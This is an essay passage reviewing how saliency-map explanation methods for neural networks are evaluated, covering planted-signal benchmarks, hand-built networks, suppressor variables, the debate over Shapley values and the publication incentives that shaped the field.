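This test can penalise a correct map. In the two-unit network from the beginning, $f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ both give 1. Gradient times input returns $(2, -1)$ for the first and $(3, -2)$ for the second. Both maps are correct, because $x_1$ adds one more and $x_2$ subtracts one more, which leaves the output the same. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, so they would see a rise from 2 to 3 with no change in the output.

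### When the network has a choice

A year later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built networks with deliberate defects. They trained one network on pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds without animals, it gave 97% of them the label of the matching animal. They concluded that a correct saliency map should mark the background and leave the animal blank.

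They compared the maps of 15 methods with this ideal mask using the structural similarity index. Most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08. They also compared the maps with a second mask, which weights the background by the method's own map of the empty background, so the scores mainly measure whether a method's maps are consistent with each other. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this mask, and VarGrad came first with 0.98.

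A more basic problem is that the network may still use the animal, even though the 97% shows that the background is enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. As with the duplicate features that mislead ROAR, a network can use the animal, the background or both without losing accuracy, and each choice has a different correct map. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still contains the outline of a dog.

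A network may also use less of the relevant information than its designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that rewards maps for highlighting both would score an unfaithful map of this network above a faithful one.

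This problem is less of a concern for the pasted objects, since the scene network does no better than chance when given only the object. But the network had not been trained on objects against plain grey, and Zhou and colleagues note that it might have failed because the image was unfamiliar.

### Results when only the planted signal helps

If image labels are assigned at random, a network can predict them reliably only from an alteration added to match the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks from scratch on this principle, each on 2,000 photographs of two similar birds. They used five alterations: adding a watermark, blurring the surroundings, darkening the centre, shifting the colours of a vertical stripe, and adding noise to a stripe. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so almost all the attribution in their saliency maps should fall within the altered region.

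None of the five methods managed this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP, a family of methods that assign credit by averaging over combinations of features. On average, it placed 69% of its score in altered regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would place 40% there. The methods often found a watermark when it was present, but were worse at showing when its absence had determined the network's answer. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so more dependent on the alteration, only SHAP on watermarks placed clearly more of its score on the altered regions.

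The target of 100% is probably too strict for some alterations. A network may compare the centre of a photograph with the edges to tell whether the centre is unusually dark. Pixels outside the altered region carry no information about a coin toss on their own, but they can help the network interpret the pixels inside, so a faithful map would give them some credit. This argument is weaker for the watermark, which a network can recognise without using other pixels.

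The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article in the positive ones to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". They trained a network that weights words by "attention", which some researchers read as a measure of importance. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

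### Writing the weights by hand

If training is what makes the answer uncertain, one can skip it. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weights of a network that looks at coloured patches on a plain background and names the colour with the most pixels. Its basic part recognises a single whole number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

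For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x = N$. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match, which the network checks with $\text{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$. Later layers count the matching pixels. The finished network can have 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and we know for certain what it uses, because every pixel in the patches counts equally.

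Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed with a baseline of the actual background colour, a very dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the picture into regions. DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often marked evidence for a colour as evidence against it, or the reverse.

Integrated gradients fails because its baseline was a black picture, while Zhang and colleagues were asking about the difference from an empty background. One version of their network also reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black. Turning the background black could change that version's output, so attributing some of the output to the background is not necessarily a mistake.

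In this network, every coloured pixel also sits exactly on the peak of a function like $I_5$, which rises from 0 at $x = 4$ to 1 at $x = 5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 6$. A small change in either direction lowers the score. The gradient is undefined at the peak, but the usual software convention returns 1, as if a higher value would raise the score. A trained network is unlikely to put all its inputs on peaks.

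Hand-built networks are useful for checking other tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by agreement with the known answer and by an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank picture and measures how quickly the output rises. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 when it reacted to them. For a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Trained networks often react badly to unfamiliar pictures, so these results support the old complaint about deleting pixels without retraining.

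### Measuring what a trained network uses

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, took a different approach to networks that ignore a planted feature. They train the network first and then measure what it uses. Their starting point is FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-drawn birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A program can redraw a bird without its wings and fill in the background that was behind them. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so these don't confuse the network. The importance of part $S_j$ is the change when it is gone:

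$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If the network ignores the wings, the wings get zero, whatever the designer had in mind. This also works for inaccurate networks.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, converted the outlines into time series, and added a table with three variables. They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. On silhouettes, the overlap between the map and the known answer was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect. LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score, 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant places. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, the same as chance.

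In the table, the gradient had an almost perfect overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME. The gradient scored highest because of the test's design. The known answer for a variable is the change in the output when that variable is lowered by 0.01, which is roughly 0.01 times the gradient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero measures the contribution of the variable's whole value rather than the effect of a small change.

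Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that the network uses. If a network recognises a bird by either its wings or its tail, removing just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Each score correctly measures the effect of that single removal, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses neither part.

### Can people find the defect?

A map can match a known answer without helping the people who use it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

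| Method | Median rating, normal network | Median rating, network that uses backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the defective network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Participants more firmly rejected networks with other defects, such as wrong training labels, relying mainly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong.

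The maps were little help in finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and found that the map of a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned its correct label. But the network got 6.8% of its training examples wrong, so it could have failed to learn up to two thirds of the flipped labels, and the flipping may have had little effect for a map to show.

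In practice, people often don't know what defect to look for. Adebayo and colleagues examined this problem in 2022 with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For images that contained a tag, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, both for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks that didn't.

| Data | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
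| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is best at marking the tag when the network relies on it, but it also marks the tag more than the other methods do when the network doesn't. For dogs, the gradient's maps are closer to the ideal for the normal network than for the defective one. Individual scores are hard to interpret because an ideal map is blank almost everywhere, so any mostly dark map will agree with much of it. The differences between networks are more informative, and they are small. All the methods do poorly when the signal is a blurred background instead of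 a tag.

If an image has no tag, even a perfect map can't show that the network relies on tags. To find this out, someone who doesn't already suspect it has to come across a tagged image by luck and also ask for the map of the right class.

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some knew in advance about the possible false clues. In both groups, the median rating of defective networks was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, so the maps made people more doubtful, but not doubtful enough to reject the network. The median was 2 only when participants had advance knowledge and used TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. In this case, a user could choose tags as the concept.

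*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may reveal false clues nobody suspected.

### From planted signals to natural ones

Yang and Kim expect methods that fail their test to fail on natural photographs too. This seems right for guided backpropagation, which had already failed the randomisation tests on ordinary photographs. But a method can also fail an artificial test because of something ordinary networks don't have, like the peaks in the colour detector. Rankings of methods carry over even less well than failures. In a single study, the gradient was nearly perfect on one kind of data and no better than chance on another.

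Planted signals also differ systematically from natural ones because they must have a location, so that a researcher can check whether a map marks the right region. A natural shortcut may have none, as with a network mentioned by Adebayo and colleagues that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. A scanner might slightly change the contrast of the whole picture, and it isn't clear what a heatmap of that should look like. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that existing evaluations might not transfer to real situations and called for a shared collection of decoy data sets and defective models.

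Testing on natural photographs means going back to indirect measures. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026), Kavak and Wachinger examined new versions of integrated gradients that use an image generator. These replace the black baseline with noise that the generator has matched to the picture, and the straight line with a curved path. In a comparison of 15 methods on three collections of photographs and two networks, a straight line from plain random noise did about as well as the generators or better. On a deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.127, against 0.136 and 0.156 for the two generators. Averaging over 16 noise images lowered its score to 0.090.

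This careful comparison shows that the generators are probably unnecessary, but none of its nine measures uses a known answer. The deletion test replaces pixels with the average colour of the training photographs, which is probably close to mid-grey, the average of the random noise. The test may therefore favour noise over a black baseline because both the test and the noise baseline measure the effect of turning pixels grey. The comparison with the generators is fairer, since they also start from noise. The indirect measures also still reward some old mistakes. Deconvolution's maps for the right class and for a random class were practically identical, yet their brightest pixel fell on the object 78% of the time.

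### What was missing in 2014

In 2014, researchers could have run the watermark test on deconvolution, the gradient and, from December, guided backpropagation using pictures that were already available. The dogs and birds in the 2020 benchmark came from collections published in 2012 and 2011, and it takes only a few lines of code to simulate coin tosses and add watermarks. The pasted objects would have been harder because they depend on a large collection of outlined objects that appeared only in 2014.

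Computing power was probably sufficient too. The network in the 2020 benchmark has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, as many as AlexNet had in 2012. Simonyan and colleagues had already computed gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Zhou and colleagues used a sixth as many, 200,000 in total, or 2,000 for each of their 100 networks. However, their networks had a 34-layer design that didn't exist in 2014, and 30 of them still fell short of the required accuracy. An older network might not have learned to detect a slight change of colour from so few examples, but a large watermark should have been easier.

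The necessary software also existed. Anyone who could draw a gradient map already had the code to train a network and compute its gradients, and Caffe, a free toolkit for image networks, was public by 2014. Libraries that offer a dozen saliency methods came later, but nobody needed one when there were only three methods to compare. A hand-built colour counter requires only ReLUs and arithmetic.

The basic idea was also already available. Ecologists had used it ten years earlier, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their three-variable table from a benchmark that Cortez and Embrechts published in 2013. But people hadn't worked out how to make sure that a network uses the planted signal, and even the benchmarks of 2019 and 2020 didn't fully solve this. Zhou and colleagues found the weakness and a remedy within about two years of the first of those benchmarks, because by then they had benchmarks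 to criticise. Building benchmarks earlier would probably have led to an earlier correction.

A simple test in 2014 might still have given the wrong result. Guided backpropagation marks a visible tag better than the other methods do when the network relies on it, so a test with only that network would have made it look best. Showing that it also marks the tag when the network doesn't rely on it requires a second network, for example one trained on pictures where the tag appears at random. Training that network takes little compute, but researchers would have had to think of including it.

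The lack of demand is easier to see. The machine learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of the study of defective models. In one of them, from 2020, the reviewer observed that many papers gave debugging as a main reason for interpreting models but, with a few exceptions, hadn't tested their methods for this purpose and had "settled for nice looking visualizations". That is one person's impression, but it fits the wolf and husky experiment, which tested people's trust rather than the maps.

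Technical difficulty might explain a delay of a year or so, and it helps explain why the first benchmarks had flaws. It can't explain most of the 67 months between the gradient method and the first benchmark. One researcher could probably have built a crude benchmark with a watermark, two networks and three methods in a few weeks.

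## Explaining the data and explaining the model

Before building a benchmark, a researcher has to decide what a correct map would show. A network might, for example, diagnose a disease from a marker in the blood. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between them, so the network uses the patient's sex to correct the reading. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe a case like this in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI means explainable AI). They warn that a doctor who learns that sex influences the network may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. Leaving sex out of the map would prevent this mistake but misrepresent how the network makes its diagnosis.

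### Two definitions of importance

Wilming and colleagues define one set of features from the data alone:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{data}} = \{\, i : x_i \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent} \,\}$$

where $y$ is the label. A feature belongs to this set if knowing its value, and nothing else, changes the odds of some label.

The other set contains the features that influence the model's output. Wilming and colleagues spell this out only for linear models, where it means the features with non-zero weights. An axiom called Dummy, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss, suggests a version for any model $f$:

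$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{model}} = \{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x') \text{ for some } x, x' \text{ that differ only in feature } i \,\}$$

$\mathcal{F}_{\text{data}}$ is defined without a model and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{model}}$ without labels, so there is no reason to expect them to contain the same features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

The simplest case where the two sets differ comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two measurement channels. One picks up a brain signal $s$ mixed with the heartbeat $d$, and the other picks up only the heartbeat:

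$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the label be $s$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a map that drops the signs gives both channels the same importance.

On its own, $x_2$ is useless, because the heartbeat is independent of the signal. With $x_1$ alone, the best linear prediction is

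$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, x_1)}{\text{Var}(x_1)}\,x_1 = \frac{x_1}{2}$$

and the error is $s - (s + d)/2 = (s - d)/2$, which has a variance of $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$.

| Channels available | Best linear prediction of $s$ | Error variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1/2$ | 0.5 |
| Both | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 |

So the model uses $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the label in the data. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and it can get a larger weight than an informative feature. In another example from the same paper, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the class to 0.92.

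Deletion tests rate the suppressor as important. Setting $x_2$ to its mean of 0 leaves $f = s + d$, and the error variance rises from 0 to 1. Retraining, as ROAR does, only reduces the rise to 0.5. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object to both kinds of test because a method that marks suppressors will look faithful. This is a fault only if the map is supposed to describe the data.

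They also ask whether such a model "uses" $x_2$ at all, and the answer depends on how $x_2$ changes. If $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, then $x = (3, 2)$ and the output is 1. If the heartbeat gets stronger and $d$ becomes 3, $x$ becomes $(4, 3)$ and the output is still 1. But if someone edits the recording and raises only $x_2$, $x$ becomes $(3, 3)$ and the output falls to 0. The definition of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{model}}$ is about edits of this kind, and so is the gradient. The effect of the patient's heart beating harder is a different quantity, and it can't be worked out from the model alone.

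### From brain recordings to image networks

A classifier works backwards from the measurements to the signal. Haufe and colleagues call its weights a filter, and they recommend converting the filter into a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the measurements. For a single output the pattern is, up to scale,

$$a_i = \text{Cov}\big(x_i, f(x)\big)$$

In the example, $\text{Cov}(s + d,\, s) = 1$ and $\text{Cov}(d,\, s) = 0$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, but a good filter is enough for a device that reads a paralysed patient's brain signals.

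The pattern has its own weakness because it can mark a channel that the model doesn't use. If we add such a channel, $x_3 = s$, its covariance with the output is 1, so the pattern becomes $(1, 0, 1)$.

The paper appeared online in *NeuroImage* on 15 November 2013, a month before Simonyan and colleagues posted the gradient method, and won the journal's award for the best single paper of 2014. It warns that nonlinear models have the same problem. Yet it took until May 2017, 42 months after the warning, for *Learning how to explain neural networks* to apply the argument to deep image networks in detail. The two lines of work were connected through TU Berlin. Haufe was in the machine learning group there, and Klaus-Robert Müller, also at the university, co-wrote Baehrens and colleagues' 2009 paper, the LRP paper and the 2017 paper.

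Kindermans and colleagues used the same two-feature example. On a purely linear network, the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all return the weights. LRP returns the weights times the input, which still includes the distractor (the part of the input unrelated to the label). Because the weights have to cancel the distractor, they must change direction when it does, even if the signal stays the same, so they largely reflect the distractor.

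To see whether this matters in practice, Kindermans and colleagues examined individual units of the VGG-16 network. For each unit, they subtracted an estimate of its signal from the input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output, with a worse prediction indicating a better estimate. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were hardly better than random directions, while patterns learned from data did much better. This suggests that much of what the units do is cancel out parts of the input other than the signal. The comparison favours the patterns, however, because they were derived by optimising the same measure, although they were tested on new images.

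PatternNet runs the backward pass with patterns in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution runs it with the product of the weights and patterns. Both methods solve the two-feature example.

### Scoring maps against the data

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark from this example in 2021. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers to separate two classes. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. Because the signal and distractor overlap in the upper left, a classifier can use the upper right to subtract the distractor. By the data definition, a map should mark only the two left corners.

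Each map's score was the chance that a pixel with signal ranks above a pixel without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LRP and the shuffling methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

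This is good evidence that users shouldn't read LIME or LRP maps as a guide to what is related to the label, but not that the maps are wrong about the classifier. The answer key comes from how the data were made, so it would be the same for a classifier that used only one corner. Someone could score close to 1 without any classifier, by checking each pixel's correlation with the label. The linear pattern was very unlikely to be outscored, because on data like these it is an estimate of the answer key.

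Some evidence suggests that the winning methods explain the data more than the model. Wilming and colleagues noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced maps for single images that were almost identical to the average map over all images, which is consistent with PatternAttribution's failure on the weight test.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) later derived algebraically the score each method gives a suppressor. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all give it a non-zero score. The methods that give it exactly zero, such as the pattern, all use the correlations in the training data.

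The data definition also has trouble with interactions. If two coins are tossed and the label is 1 when they land differently, neither coin alone carries any information about the label. Neither therefore belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{data}}$, even though together they determine the label, and the definition would require a blank map even for a perfect model. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their definition considers features one at a time and that interactions need further work. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the benchmark to non-linear image problems and treats the location of planted shapes as the right answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reports fewer false marks on these problems with a method called PatternLocal. Like LIME, PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation around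 one input, but it then converts the approximation's weights into something like a pattern.

### The debate over Shapley values

The obvious reply to the suppressor argument is that a method faithful to the model should mark $x_2$. Researchers had much the same dispute over Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the input's features one at a time. Computing the expected output requires filling in the features that are still hidden. The interventional version draws their values from the data without regard to the revealed features, while the observational version draws them from cases that agree with the revealed features.

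In the two-channel model at $x = (3, 2)$, with $s$ and $d$ normally distributed, the expected output is 0 before any input is revealed and the final output is 1. In the observational version, revealing $x_2$ first leaves the expected output at 0, because the heartbeat carries no information about $s$. Revealing $x_1$ first raises it to 1.5, and revealing $x_2$ then lowers it to 1. The score of $x_2$ is the average of its two changes, 0 and −0.5, which is −0.25.

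| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Even the version that takes the data into account gives the suppressor a nonzero value, which is right if the question is what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is known.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version, because the observational one can credit features that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues show this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features in the model, while the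 interventional values gave it none. The objection to the interventional version is that it combines values that never occur together, so it evaluates the model on people who could not exist.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they offer an experiment for each side. For the model side, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, and then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, up to ten of them. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is

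$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and this is exactly how much the model's raw score changes when the feature is set to its average.

The more informative experiment, for the data side, used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it shares credit within such groups. But a less sparse model with interventional values did about as well and took seconds to fit, while the observational computation took six hours. A biologist who wants to learn about genes may therefore do better to use a less sparse model than to switch to observational values.

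If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model relies on, the reply is right, because the map should mark $x_2$ and the pattern's zero is wrong about the model. The critics are right about what users do with such a map. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove the effect of sex from another feature. A saliency map looks the same in both cases, and an employer who deletes the attribute in the second case could make the model less fair.

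They conclude that researchers should state formally what a map is for before designing a method. They doubt that one map can tell a regulator whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs can be dropped. They also criticise the LIME paper for never defining which features would be correct to highlight. This is not quite fair, because its test on classifiers limited to ten words defined the correct features as the words the classifier used.

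Other papers do mix the two targets. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) write that a feature without information about the label "cannot be used to predict the label", and they call maps that mark such features unfaithful. The heartbeat channel is a counterexample. Their claim also contradicts their own formal definition of the signal as the smallest set of features that preserves everything the input reveals about the label. Since $x_1$ alone is not enough, that set must include $x_2$.

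In their otherwise careful benchmark, Zhou and colleagues require that a map give no credit to features that are independent of the label, on the grounds that relying on them can only hurt performance. This holds for their example of a white border added to random images, provided the border has no connection to anything useful, but it doesn't hold for suppressors.

### Scoring a map against an outline

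Localisation tests also depend on a person, who outlines the object in each photograph. In one version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls on the labelled object, and the result is the share of hits over many photographs. Other versions measure how much of the map lies inside the outline, or how well a box drawn around the bright area matches a box drawn by a person.

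An outline can miss features that are related to the label, as well as features that the model uses. If most camels in a data set stand on sand, the sand predicts the label, so Bhalla and colleagues count it as signal, but a person outlining the camel leaves it out.

Suppose a network relies mainly on the object in 70% of photographs and on the background in the rest. A perfectly faithful method, whose brightest pixel always falls on what the network relies on most, scores 0.7 in the pointing game. A method that marks the object every time, whatever the network does, scores 1. A method whose output does not depend on the network, but which finds the object in 70% of photographs, also scores 0.7. The score depends on both the quality of the map and the behaviour of the network, and separating the two requires independent evidence about one of them.

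Localisation tests are still useful when the aim is to find objects, as it was in the contest Simonyan and colleagues entered. They can also support a claim about faithfulness if there is separate evidence that the network relies on the object. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing a text model's chosen words with words people had marked, or a cancer model's maps with scientific knowledge.

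### The tag on the horse photographs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a case of this kind in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine a classifier that recognised horses, and the maps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner of some pictures. The tag was common on horse photographs and rare on others, so it helped to predict the label. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse.

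A localisation test would count a map with its brightest pixel on the tag as a miss, because the tag lies outside the outline of the horse. It would count a map that marked the horse as a hit, even though that map would hide the fault. A company that picked its saliency method by localisation score could easily choose one that never shows such tags.

The edited pictures establish that the classifier relied on the tag. The map alone would not be enough, because LRP also marked useless watermarks when Clark and colleagues ran it with the horse study's settings in their watermark experiments. LRP may therefore have been right about the tag in the horse study partly because the tag stood out.

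The same experiment suggests that suppressors don't explain which parts of a photograph these maps highlight. If networks learn to cancel a useless watermark, and maps reflect this, then maps should give watermarks more importance for networks trained with useless watermarks than for networks trained without any. Clark and colleagues found the reverse with all five methods. Suppressors are still a real problem for anyone interpreting a correct map.

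### How the confusion could have delayed testing

If a saliency map counts as correct when it matches the object in the image, then an evaluation with numerical scores, a public data set and a leaderboard existed from December 2013. A researcher who accepted that standard had no reason to build networks with known answers, since people had already outlined the objects by hand.

The confusion could also have protected methods from bad results. A defender can answer that the network must be using the background when a map marks the background, and that the object predicts the label when a map marks only the object. Unless someone fixes the target in advance, hardly any map of an ordinary photograph can count as an error. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which a method defines the problem it solves.

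The record supports parts of this account. Papers treated agreement with people as evidence for their methods, and as late as 2023 one explicitly stated the mistaken link between the data and the model. The warning from brain research was published before the gradient method, but it took three and a half years to be fully applied to image networks, even though the people involved were closely connected.

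None of the papers discussed here reports postponing a known-answer test for these reasons, so the claim that researchers did so is an inference. Two of the papers count against a strong version of it. Samek and colleagues knew about localisation in 2015 and developed deletion tests anyway. Sundararajan and colleagues saw what was wrong with localisation tests in 2017, but turned to axioms instead of planting a signal. For them, at least, being clear about the target was not enough to lead to a known-answer test.

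## What publication rewarded

In 2015, a researcher who doubted saliency maps could have spent a few months building either a known-answer test or a new saliency method. Jobs in machine learning depend heavily on papers at a handful of large conferences. If a new method was the surer way to publish there, even researchers who thought tests were needed would have produced many methods and few tests.

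To state the hypothesis more exactly, let $p$ be the chance that a conference accepts a paper, $c$ the credit that the paper then brings, and $t$ the months of work it takes. The claim is that, until about 2018,

$$\frac{p_{\text{method}}\; c_{\text{method}}}{t_{\text{method}}} > \frac{p_{\text{test}}\; c_{\text{test}}}{t_{\text{test}}}$$

or at least that researchers believed this, since they have to choose a project before they know how reviewers will receive it. Nobody recorded these quantities at the time. The evidence consists of counts of published papers, the reviews that a few of them received, and comparisons with other areas of research.

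### What the published papers contain

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers on explaining machine learning models, published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new method. Among those 312, 33% supported the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a study with users. Leading conferences therefore accepted about a hundred methods with only examples as support, so reviewers evidently did not insist on more, although the other two thirds of the papers provided it.

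The quantitative evaluations were mostly not known-answer tests. Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations in 361 papers, which include some that only apply or evaluate a method. Counting the references in their overview gives these rough totals:

| What the explanation is compared with | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| The answer that people expect | about 62 |
| The signal in artificial data made for the purpose | about 18 |
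| The workings of a transparent model | about 7 |

Only about 25 papers, or 7%, ran something like a known-answer test, even if no paper appears in both of the last two rows. Comparisons with people's expectations were more than twice as common. An author who wanted to publish might well prefer these comparisons, because the object outlines already exist and a method with attractive maps will probably do well. But an author who mistakenly believed that the object in the photograph was the right answer would have made the same choice.

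The preference for new methods persisted years after the tests had appeared. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, all from three of the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 17% proposed a new way to measure the quality of explanations, with some papers possibly counted in both groups. While 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

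These percentages are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The questions also covered only what the papers claim, so some of the 56% may have run a test that doesn't measure faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has reversed the natural order of research by developing methods before settling what they are for and how to tell whether they work. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that publication rewards were the reason, because the number of published papers depends on how many people submit as well as on how many reviewers accept. Suppose a conference publishes 100 methods and 20 tests. If it received 300 methods and 60 tests, reviewers accepted a third of each. If it received 300 methods and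 200 tests, they accepted a third of the methods but only a tenth of the tests. Reviewers are biased against tests only in the second case. In the first, people submit fewer tests, perhaps because they expect less credit for them or because they enjoy inventing methods more.

The 17% share isn't obviously too low, either. A good test can serve hundreds of methods, so a field needs fewer tests than methods. And 17% of 617 papers is about 105 new measures in two years, which is a lot. By then the field probably had enough measures but too little agreement about which ones to trust.

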